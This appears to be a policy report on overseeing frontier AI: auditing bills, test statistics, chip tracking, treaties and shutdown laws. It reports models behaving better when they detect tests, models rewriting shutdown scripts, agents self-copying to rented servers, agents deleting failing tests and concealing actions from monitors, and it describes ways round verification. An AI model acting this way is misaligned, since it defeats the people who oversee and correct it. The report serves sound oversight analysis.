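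After each report, the company has 14 days to explain how it will fix the problems, and the organisation then has seven days to say whether the plan is enough. If the organisation later learns something that undermines its findings, it must report again within a week. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then issue an emergency order. A company that withholds access or skips a report faces civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

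But the July text leaves the Commerce Department to decide by regulation when a company must carry out the recommended fixes. If the department wrote weak rules, a company could answer every report on time, promise improvements and change very little. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed the verification model and supports the bill, wants the government to be able to push companies to close gaps early, not only when a catastrophe is imminent.

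The standard for verification organisations is also odd. The bill calls a company's precautions acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the size and probability of each. Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. With a 10% chance, the expected loss is $100 billion and it fails. Nobody can currently measure such a probability well enough to tell 1% from 10%, and the developer will usually know more than the examiner about the benefits. Deciding how much weight to give a permanent loss of human control is even harder.

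The bill only partly covers takeover by people. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades the control of its developer "or a user", if this could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. A model that secretly served a company's chief executive while running an army's drones might count. A model that openly obeyed a president during a coup probably wouldn't, unless the plotters used it for something else the definition lists, such as building a biological weapon. Verification organisations would have little reason to ask who inside a company could give a model such orders.

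The first reports would also come late. If the July text became law on 1 July 2027, the Commerce Department would have until late December to write the licensing rules. Even if it licensed the first organisation on the day of that deadline, the largest developers could wait another year before hiring one, and the first report might not arrive until mid-2029.

Trahan has since revised the bill. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would add audits and disclosures about recursive self-improvement, and that Obernolte had not signed on. The audits would fill a gap, since an auditor who examines one model at a time could easily miss how quickly new models are replacing old ones.

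### What a test can detect

Even an examiner with full access has to draw conclusions from a limited number of tests. If a model behaves in a certain way in a share q of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in n runs is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

In one set of tests with a model's safeguards switched off, the UK AI Security Institute found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8.2%. At that rate, an evaluator who did 20 runs would have about an 82% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once (1 − 0.918^20). If the model did it only once in a thousand runs, that chance would fall to about 2%, and the evaluator would need roughly 3,000 runs to raise it to 95%.

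A clean result is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. An evaluator who sees no misbehavior in 122 runs can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 2.4%. If the company makes 10,000 similar runs a day, that still allows up to 240 incidents daily. The 2.4% figure also assumes that the runs are independent, which they rarely are because evaluators often repeat a few scenarios. Repeating one scenario a thousand times reveals little about whether the model misbehaves in others.

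Models that recognise tests, as OpenAI's Astra reportedly did about half the time, make the problem worse. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found that believing they were being tested led the models it studied to take fewer covert actions, while believing they weren't led them to take more.

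If a model recognises a random half of its tests and behaves perfectly in those, evaluators will observe half its true rate of misbehaviour.

| How often the model misbehaves in ordinary use | Tests it recognises | Chance of seeing it in 20 runs | In 1,000 runs | In 3,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.2% | None | 82% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 8.2% | Half | 57% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
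| 0.1% | None | 2% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.1% | Half | 1% | 39% | 78% |

The figures in the table are optimistic because models don't recognise tests at random. A model is most likely to notice a test when the situation looks staged, such as when it finds unsecured internet access alongside a document about its own replacement. Evaluators rely on such situations to bring out dangerous behaviour. If the model recognises every test of one kind, repeating that test won't reveal dangerous behaviour, however many times it is run.

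Evaluators with deeper access can alter a model's internal workings so that it is less likely to detect that it is being tested. Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and found that the model then misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. An outside auditor could repeat the experiment only with access to the model's weights.

The other is to read records of the model's ordinary work rather than staged tests. An embedded evaluator who sampled 3,000 real tasks would have a 95% chance of including at least one case of a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand tasks. She would still have to notice it in the log, and a model may also behave better in ordinary work if it suspects that someone reads its logs. Even so, access to these records is a strong argument for embedding evaluators rather than sending auditors a copy of the model to test.

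### Who chooses and pays the examiner

AI auditors will face a conflict of interest that financial auditors have long faced. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed a year later, after years of misleading accounts that Andersen had approved. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and created a public board to inspect auditors. A firm that evaluates a developer's models and also sells it security advice would have a similar conflict.

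An audit can also fail because the auditor trusts the wrong documents. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 when €1.9 billion in its accounts turned out to be missing. The *Financial Times* reported that its auditor, EY, had gone more than three years without asking a Singapore bank directly whether it held Wirecard's money, and had relied instead on documents from a trustee and Wirecard. An auditor at an AI company would make the same mistake by accepting the company's summary of its logs without checking the logs.

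The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the real figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. Measuring emissions is much easier than judging the safety of an AI model, so an AI auditor who wanted to please a client would probably be harder to catch.

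The FRONTIER Act would let a developer choose among licensed verification organisations. Fathom argues that competition will push these organisations to improve their methods, and that the government can revoke the licence of one whose work proves inadequate. But the organisations would be competing for developers' business, and a developer might prefer a lenient one. Officials would revoke a licence only after they discovered the leniency, perhaps because something had gone wrong. The bill also protects licensed organisations from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim would have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that an organisation's wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Few organisations might be willing to take on the work without this protection, but it leaves a careless verifier with little to lose besides its licence.

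The bill would require verification organisations to disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the AI industry. The Government Accountability Office would report to Congress every year on whether they were independent. The Commerce Department could also order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, similar to the rechecks in Gujarat. The main safeguard the bill lacks is random assignment of verifiers to developers, with payment from a common fund to which all the large developers contribute. With only a few verifiers and developers, the assignments would be easy to administer.

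California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits for injury or damage. This would have encouraged companies to volunteer for certification, but also to seek the least demanding certifier. AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let members of the public report their misconduct. Enrolment alone doesn't show that an auditor is competent, and neither would registration under a draft bill that Anthropic showed to lawmakers. That bill would require outside evaluators to register with the Commerce Department and report certain imminent risks within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

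Aviation shows the risk of relying on examiners who work for the company they examine. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some employees of aircraft makers do certification work on its behalf, because they know the aircraft and the agency lacks the staff. Boeing employees did much of this work on the 737 MAX. Two of these planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. In a 2016 Boeing survey that congressional investigators later published, 39% of respondents in this role said they had perceived possible undue pressure. In 2020 Congress gave the FAA the power to approve new appointees to the role and set penalties for supervisors who interfere with their work.

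Embedded AI evaluators could come under pressure from the company even if, unlike Boeing's certifiers, they worked for another organisation. They would depend on the company for desks and access, and some would hope for a job there. A law could bar the company from hiring evaluators for two years after their posting ends, and from removing one without an official's consent. Regular rotation would also help. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally moves the inspectors it stations at reactors within seven years. Given the pace of AI development, one or two years might be a better limit for AI evaluators.

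### Government or private testers

The SAFE draft relies on government testers, and the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act on private ones, as Hashim and colleagues note.

Government testers can use secret information. An evaluator testing whether a model could help someone design a nuclear weapon has to know which answers are correct, and many of those answers are classified. A private firm would need clearances, which can take months to obtain. Government staff also don't compete for the developers' business, and they can pass a warning directly to an official with the power to act.

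Pay makes it hard for the government to recruit auditors and evaluators. Most US civil servants can't earn much more than about $200,000 a year, and leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times that. A non-profit can pay more than the government and hire faster, but it can't match the companies either. Congress could create special pay scales, as it has for some financial regulators, but it would have to keep funding them. A licensing system lets the government use private specialists and employ only enough of its own to check their work.

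Private evaluators may find it easier than government ones to get honest answers from developers. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the June 2026 export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw two models from public access, and that the administration asked OpenAI to limit the rollout of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A developer that has seen this may tell a government evaluator as little as it can. But a private evaluator who withheld developers' answers from the government would be of little use in an emergency, which is why the 72-hour reporting duties matter.

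The government can classify what its examiners find, leaving the public no way to judge it. A private evaluator usually signs a confidentiality agreement, and the company may decide what she can publish. To limit this secrecy, the FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Department review redactions that look too broad. The department could still protect a company the president favoured, which is another reason to let examiners report directly to Congress.

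Public employment does not guarantee independence either. In 2009, the finance professor David Beim reviewed the New York Federal Reserve's supervision of large banks at the request of its president, and found that examiners had been too deferential to the banks. Government testers have another weakness when the risk is a takeover by people, because a country's president could order them to ignore a model built for his own use. Private testers would be harder for him to command, but they would need the government's permission to see a military model. The most robust arrangement would probably use private testers whom the companies did not choose, with a small government team that repeated some of their work.

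### Pledges and the White House accord

While Congress considers these bills, companies decide for themselves which auditors and evaluators to admit. In his September essay, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded outside evaluators. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026).

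METR's investigation at Anthropic lasted 78 days and must have started by 19 August, weeks before the pledge. Its access let METR measure the company's speed-up from internal data that no outsider could otherwise have seen. But Anthropic removed so much of the evidence before publication that readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. At OpenAI, a permanent evaluator could have followed up the earlier warnings that METR's six-day review left out.

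The White House accord covers more companies. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed it with President Trump in September, and it relies largely on voluntary measures such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, AP reports. Trump has since created a Super Intelligence Force to oversee AI. Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026) reports that its head is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton oversaw the board that inspects financial auditors when he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2017 to 2020. The Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, Hashim and colleagues report.

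A company can meet that deadline by signing a contract, whatever the contract allows the auditor to do. The audits' value will depend on whether they cover internal models, whether the auditor can publish or report to officials without the company's approval, and whether the company can dismiss an auditor whose findings it dislikes. Because the accord is voluntary, the Force can't fine a company that agrees to a weak audit, though the administration could apply pressure in other ways, as it did in June. Illinois will be able to enforce its own audit requirement from 2028.

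## Tracking chips and verifying limits across borders

Auditors can examine a company only if it lets them in or a law compels it to. A government that suspects a foreign company or a secret domestic project of training a forbidden model needs outside evidence, much of which comes from hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) explains that people can copy data and algorithms in secret, but chips are physical objects that sellers can count and governments can withhold.

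Few companies can make these chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of Nvidia's, and TSMC's best production lines need machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, builds. Developers install the chips in large data centers that use a lot of electricity and give off a lot of heat.

### How much hardware a large run needs

If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, as in the earlier examples, then a training run of 10^26 operations that lasts 90 days (about 7.8 × 10^6 seconds) needs

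10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 32,000 chips.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of 16 Nvidia H100 chips at about $500,000, so 32,000 would cost about $1 billion. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, they would draw about 45 megawatts, roughly as much as 37,000 American homes use on average.

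| Size of run | Chips for 90 days | Power | Chips for a year | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | 32,000 | 45 MW | 7,900 | 11 MW |
| 10^25 operations | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | 790 | 1.1 MW |
| 10^24 operations | 320 | 0.45 MW | 79 | 0.11 MW |

Lower limits on computation are safer in theory but harder to police. A 90-day run of 10^26 operations would be hard to hide from a determined intelligence service. A 90-day run of 10^25 would be much easier to hide, because it would draw 4.5 megawatts, as many ordinary factories and data centres do. A developer could spread either run over a year and use a quarter of the chips. The machines for a run of 10^24 would fit in a large server room.

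### From registers to inspections

A register records who owns each advanced chip and where it is. President Biden took a step towards one in October 2023, when he ordered American companies to report computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s at their maximum speed. The 32,000 chips above would have fallen below that threshold, though the same order also required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Registering new chips is fairly simple because few companies make them. Older chips are harder to find, but Scher and colleagues argue that governments have to find them because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

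A developer can also rent chips without owning any, a problem that identity checks on cloud customers address. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department announced a rule on this, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre will provide a company based in China or certain other countries with more than 12 million units of computing, measured as "total processing performance". An H100 counts as 15,824 units, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s, which would take more than a year to perform 10^25 operations.

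A customer could stay below that amount by renting from several unconnected suppliers through front companies. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would let the department require a license for rentals that pose a serious risk to national security (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). Neither measure would reveal what an American company trains in the United States.

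Location checks can show whether a chip has left the country it is supposed to be in. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method that relies on signal delay. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. A server in Singapore should get a reply from a chip in southern Malaysia within a few milliseconds. If smugglers moved the chip to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, the round trip through optical fibre would take at least 26 milliseconds. Smugglers can add delay to make a chip seem further away than it is, but they can't make it seem nearer. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and puts it in another device in Malaysia.

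None of these checks shows what a chip is computing. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the model weights in their memory, while the developer keeps a record of the training run. Inspectors would then read the fingerprints from randomly chosen chips and repeat parts of the training to check that the record is accurate. If a country registered a million chips and secretly used 32,000 of them for a forbidden run, an inspector who checked 100 random chips would have a 96% chance of picking at least one used in the run (1 − 0.968^100). If the run used only 3,200 chips, the chance would fall to 27%, and the inspector would need to check about 930 chips to raise it to 95%. These figures assume that every chip is registered.

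*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) finds that governments could eventually combine six largely independent methods, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and whistleblower programmes. It also warns that nobody has yet built or thoroughly tested many of the devices. For now, governments can count new chips, find large sites, and probably establish which country a chip is in, but they need inspectors with physical access to establish what it is doing.

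Whistleblowers can report chip smuggling without any new technology. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay them 10% to 30% of the resulting fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill went to the House in May 2026.

### What weakens the method

Distributed training lets a developer divide a run among several sites. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained language models on eight groups of machines that exchanged 500 times less data than usual, with results about as good as ordinary training. A year later, the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on computers spread over three continents. That run took about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of 10^26, so it doesn't prove that the method works at the frontier. If it does, a developer could put 3,200 chips at each of ten sites, and each site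 would draw only 4.5 megawatts. Power records would then be much less useful, but a chip register would be less affected, because the developer would still have to obtain 32,000 chips.

Better algorithms weaken all of these tools, just as they weaken statutory thresholds. If the computation needed falls by two-thirds every year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a developer could match today's 10^26-operation model with about 3,600 chips and 5 megawatts after two years, and with about 1,200 chips after three. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced the computation needed about sevenfold. If algorithms kept improving for long enough, people could train dangerous models on ordinary home computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt anyone could or should monitor.

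A limit on training also does not cover the computation a model uses when it runs. Inspectors may struggle to tell training from ordinary use, because a model in reinforcement learning spends much of its time attempting problems, as it does when customers use it. Scher and colleagues accept that controls on use would have to be more invasive, and give this as a reason to stop training before a dangerous model exists.

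### The Megaspeed affair

The case of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, tested American chip controls in 2025 and 2026. Shilov, in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, summarises a 2025 *New York Times* investigation, which reported that Megaspeed grew out of a Chinese gaming firm's offshore unit, spent about $2 billion on Nvidia processors, and allegedly made them available to Chinese companies or sent them on to China. At the price above, $2 billion would buy about 64,000 H100s, enough for two simultaneous 90-day runs of 10^26 operations each.

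The official record establishes less than this. MeriTalk reports that the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, requested Nvidia's sales records in May 2025 and visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officials a month later. Nvidia stopped selling to the company that June. On 23 November 2026, the department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, so they need a licence to buy restricted American technology. According to Business Standard's *Why has US put Nvidia-linked Megaspeed on trade blacklist?*, the department cited a risk that the companies could be involved in diverting chips, not a finding that they had been. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

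The spying claims are also unproven. The *New York Times* reported in October that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former Megaspeed executive, Alice Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset, Lau and colleagues note. But the Attorney General has said investigators had reached no conclusion, and Beijing calls the allegation a smear.

Even on the undisputed facts, the controls worked slowly, since the government cut Megaspeed off about 17 months after Nvidia did. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says the listing omits a designation needed to cover chips made abroad, as nearly all of Nvidia's are. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* replies that a separate worldwide rule already covers advanced chips.

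A more basic gap was that Chinese companies could rent chips abroad without smuggling them. Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. Even a perfect location check would not have detected this, because the chips were where they were supposed to be. The November rule addresses this gap. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries, but exempts American-owned companies that meet reporting requirements.

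Licensed sales could matter more than smuggling. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, although none had shipped. If each chip matched an H100, together they could carry out about 27 runs of 10^26 operations at once.

### Chip provisions in the defence bill

As introduced in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would have required the Commerce Department to mandate location verification on exported chips within 180 days, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the current version would accept either location tracking or a way of monitoring inventory. This gives manufacturers more freedom, but the reliability of inventory records depends on the company that keeps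 them.

In early December 2026, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach the bill and two others to the annual defence bill. One of these, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months and restrict remote access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. The other, the Match Act, would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment, including by foreign companies such as ASML. Congress had not passed the package by 4 December, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

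Nvidia and other chip companies had said that tracking was untested and might be impossible. A few days before the agreement, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can report where its chips are. The announcement weakens their claim, though software that reports a location is easier to fool than a check based on signal delay.

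### What a treaty would have countries declare

Export controls restrict other countries but not the companies of the country that imposes them. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction, drafted an agreement that would restrict everyone. It would halt progress towards superintelligence for as long as necessary, possibly decades.

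Training above 10^24 operations would be illegal. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would need approval and monitoring, and could use only techniques on an approved list. Further training of older models could not exceed 10^23 operations. The 10^24 limit is strict, since training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations. People could still use existing models.

Each country would have to locate its existing chips, using company reports, power records and intelligence, and put any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a monitored facility. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory and check what the monitored chips were doing. At the useful speed assumed above, 16 unmonitored H100s would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations. Someone secretly combining 100 such clusters, worth about $50 million in total, could do it in 18 days if distributed training lost no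 efficiency. The draft would count clusters working together as one, but inspectors would still have to find out that they were connected.

Because better algorithms would weaken these limits, the draft also bans some AI research. To enforce the ban, governments would interview researchers and encourage whistleblowers. Perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers have the necessary skills. This is the most intrusive part of the plan, and Scher and colleagues say they would rather avoid it but see no alternative.

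The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which would approve "challenge inspections" of suspicious sites. Because the council would make proactive decisions by consensus, Article III alone would let either country block an inspection of its laboratories, and the other would have to rely on spies and satellites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's stronger rule, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of that treaty's executive council vote to stop it.

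### The US–China dialogue and the nuclear analogy

The United States and China are still far from such an agreement. In September 2026, they created a dialogue on AI and agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The United States kept chip export controls out of its proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo points out that both countries would first need domestic laws requiring companies to report serious incidents to the government. California's law did not require a report on the Hugging Face break-in, so a channel that relied on similar laws could miss an attack on a Chinese company.

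President Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). Neither government has announced a limit on training or agreed to inspections. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Beijing opposes the November chip rule.

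Supporters of a treaty point out that nuclear agreements between rivals also began modestly. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis, and later agreed to limit their weapons. But they did not accept regular inspections of each other's missile sites until a 1987 treaty, 24 years after the hotline, and few people who worry about AI takeover expect to have that long.

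The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons is strongest for materials, because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium and a frontier model needs thousands of chips, all of which are hard to make. But the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability falls by two thirds every year, unlike the amount of uranium needed for a bomb. Inspectors can find tiny traces of enriched uranium on a wall, while a chip that has trained a forbidden model may look like any other. Anyone who steals a model's weights can also copy them, which isn't possible with a warhead.

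The nuclear record is mixed too. Scher and colleagues note that India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that North Korea built them after leaving it. The treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states low, which was very valuable, but someone who believes that a single superintelligence could end human control would consider even one failure too many.

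### Privacy, sovereignty and cheating

Tracking could expose what companies and private citizens do with their computers. Present proposals pose little risk to individuals, because hardly anyone owns 16 H100s and a location check based on signal delay reveals a region rather than an address. That risk would grow if better algorithms forced governments to monitor smaller machines. Companies have more reason to worry, because inspectors might see their training methods. Fingerprints can reduce how much of a model an inspector sees, and the developer can let inspectors repeat a sample of the training on a machine that never leaves the building.

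Governments may also regard foreign tracking as spying. In July 2025, Chinese officials summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied there were any. Buyers who distrust American chips have another reason to switch to Chinese ones, and American law can't require those to report their location. A treaty could ease this distrust by having both countries approve the design of the monitoring devices. Smaller countries would still have to accept inspections under a council that at first had only two members. Scher and colleagues admit that tracking chips and researchers could help an authoritarian government, but they think the present course is more dangerous because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence.

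The hardest objection is that a country could cheat or leave the agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), another MIRI report, warns that it may be very difficult to build verification that still works when highly capable AI is helping a country cheat. Supporters reply that a secret project would need chips, electricity and skilled people, and that a mistake with any of them could reveal it. This reply is persuasive for a project with 32,000 chips, but much less so for one with 320.

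A country that openly left the agreement could train AI without hiding it. It might need a decade to rebuild if governments had dismantled their chips and factories, but Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so that people could still use existing AI. With 32,000 chips, the country would finish a training run of 10^26 operations in 90 days, and with 320,000 it would take nine. Other governments would have to notice, agree on a response and carry it out before the run finished.

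## Shutdown orders, fines and liability

Inspections and chip registers can show that a company has broken a rule. Somebody then has to stop the dangerous system, and companies have to expect to lose more than they gain by breaking the rule.

### What a shutdown order needs

Suppose agents inside an AI company begin copying themselves to rented servers at 2 a.m. on a Saturday. A government order can stop them only if someone notices the copying and tells an official who can act within hours. The law must let that official act on incomplete evidence, and the company needs an off switch that the agents can't disable. Every copy must also be on a machine controlled by the company or by someone else who will obey the order.

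If each of these five conditions held 90% of the time, independently of the others, the order would work about 59% of the time (0.9^5). Making one of them certain would raise that only to 66%.

Agents may try to disable the switch. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter and colleagues gave models a series of simple problems and warned them that a script would shut down their computer before they finished. Several models rewrote or bypassed the script, in some setups up to 97% of the time. But the script was on the machine the models were using. A switch on separate equipment that cuts off power or network access would be much harder for a model to reach, unless agents also administer that equipment.

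### The AI Kill Switch Act

H.R. 9917, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would rely on the company to carry out a shutdown. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the government would have no switch and no direct access to the company's servers. The bill would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to issue rules within 90 days of enactment. Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down.

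The Secretary must also consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the services that depend on it to an earlier version. These options make an order easier to give, because an official who could only order a total shutdown might wait too long if, for example, a hospital's software ran on the model.

The emergency power becomes available once a "covered incident" has occurred outside structured testing. There are four kinds:

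- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The Secretary acts through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The order must be proportionate to the incident. The company must carry it out as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and operating records, and confirm that it has complied. Officials then check that it has. The company can ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't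 answer within five days, the request fails. The company has 60 days to take the case to the federal appeals court in Washington.

This procedure is fast once an official knows about the incident, but a company has 15 days to report one, so the order could come two weeks after the agents began to spread. The Secretary also can't act before an incident, even if one looks likely. The low thresholds partly make up for this, since a model hiding a single action from its monitors is enough to justify an order, even if nobody is hurt.

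The same thresholds give the Secretary great discretion. A coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug is arguably pursuing an unintended goal, and large companies probably see this every day, so an official who wanted a pretext to act against a company could easily find one. But a model that helps its operator plan a coup might never cause a covered incident, because it is doing what the operator intended.

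The department could fine a company up to $2 million a day for a breach, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions, after giving it notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The bill excuses any violation caused by a "technical defect" if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, this could excuse a company whose off switch failed during an emergency, as long as it repaired the switch within those 30 days. Regular drills would expose such defects earlier, but the bill doesn't explicitly require them.

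Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that officials could use the power quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. He also expects companies to treat the government's standard as sufficient and stop competing on safety, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). His doubt about speed is well founded, given the 15 days. His other objection is weaker here, because the bill requires companies to be able to shut down their AI, and they can still compete on other aspects of safety.

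The bill's drafting date is 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, although Reason also reports concerns that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to the breach. The early date may explain why the bill fits the breach so badly. The bill remains in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Ted Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the term ends, Broadband Breakfast reports. If Congress doesn't, he can reintroduce it in January, when he joins the House Democratic leadership.

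### Other ways to halt a model

The main proposals differ over who decides and how much danger must already be visible.

| Law or proposal | Who can halt a model | What officials must show | When the company is heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary | An incident has occurred | After the order |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Commerce Secretary | Serious and immediate danger, as a sponsor describes it | The sponsors promise due process |
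| Anthropic's draft bill | Federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | Foreseeable, imminent risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage, from one of three causes | In court |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | A breach of the Act, or serious concern about systemic risk after an evaluation | Normally before the decision |

Under the SAFE draft's standard, which the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs summarised in November, officials could act on a test result before any agent had escaped. They would still have to decide how strong the evidence of immediate danger must be, and a model that conceals its intentions will leave little evidence.

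The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. It can evaluate a model and require the developer to add safeguards, restrict access, or withdraw the model from the market. The developer normally has at least ten working days to respond first, though the Commission can shorten this in an emergency. A withdrawal from the European market wouldn't stop an American developer from using the model in its own laboratory.

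Governments have already forced companies to suspend AI services under older laws. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. American export controls kept two Anthropic models offline from 12 June to 1 July 2026, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. These cases show that an order can work when the company cooperates and runs the model on servers it controls, but neither case involved a model that was trying to avoid being shut down.

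Anthropic's draft, as CNA describes it, would leave such decisions to a judge. Judges can issue emergency orders within hours, and they are a useful check on a president who wants to punish a company. But someone would first have to present convincing evidence of imminent catastrophe, possibly in the middle of the night. To allow a faster response and keep the outside check, a law could instead let an official halt a model for 72 hours and require a judge's approval to extend the halt.

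### Copies beyond the reach of an order

A shutdown order works on hosted models because users send their requests to the developer's machines. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights so that anyone can run a copy, and those copies keep working even if the developer deletes its own files. Chinese companies publish some of the strongest open-weight models, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, and American officials are debating whether to restrict them, according to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

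Theft can have the same result in minutes. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 10^12 bytes. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, copying it takes

(8 × 10^12 bits) ÷ (10^10 bits a second) = 800 seconds,

or about 13 minutes. Sixteen H100 chips, worth about $500,000, have enough memory to hold it. Even an official who answers the telephone at once could be too late to keep the model in one place.

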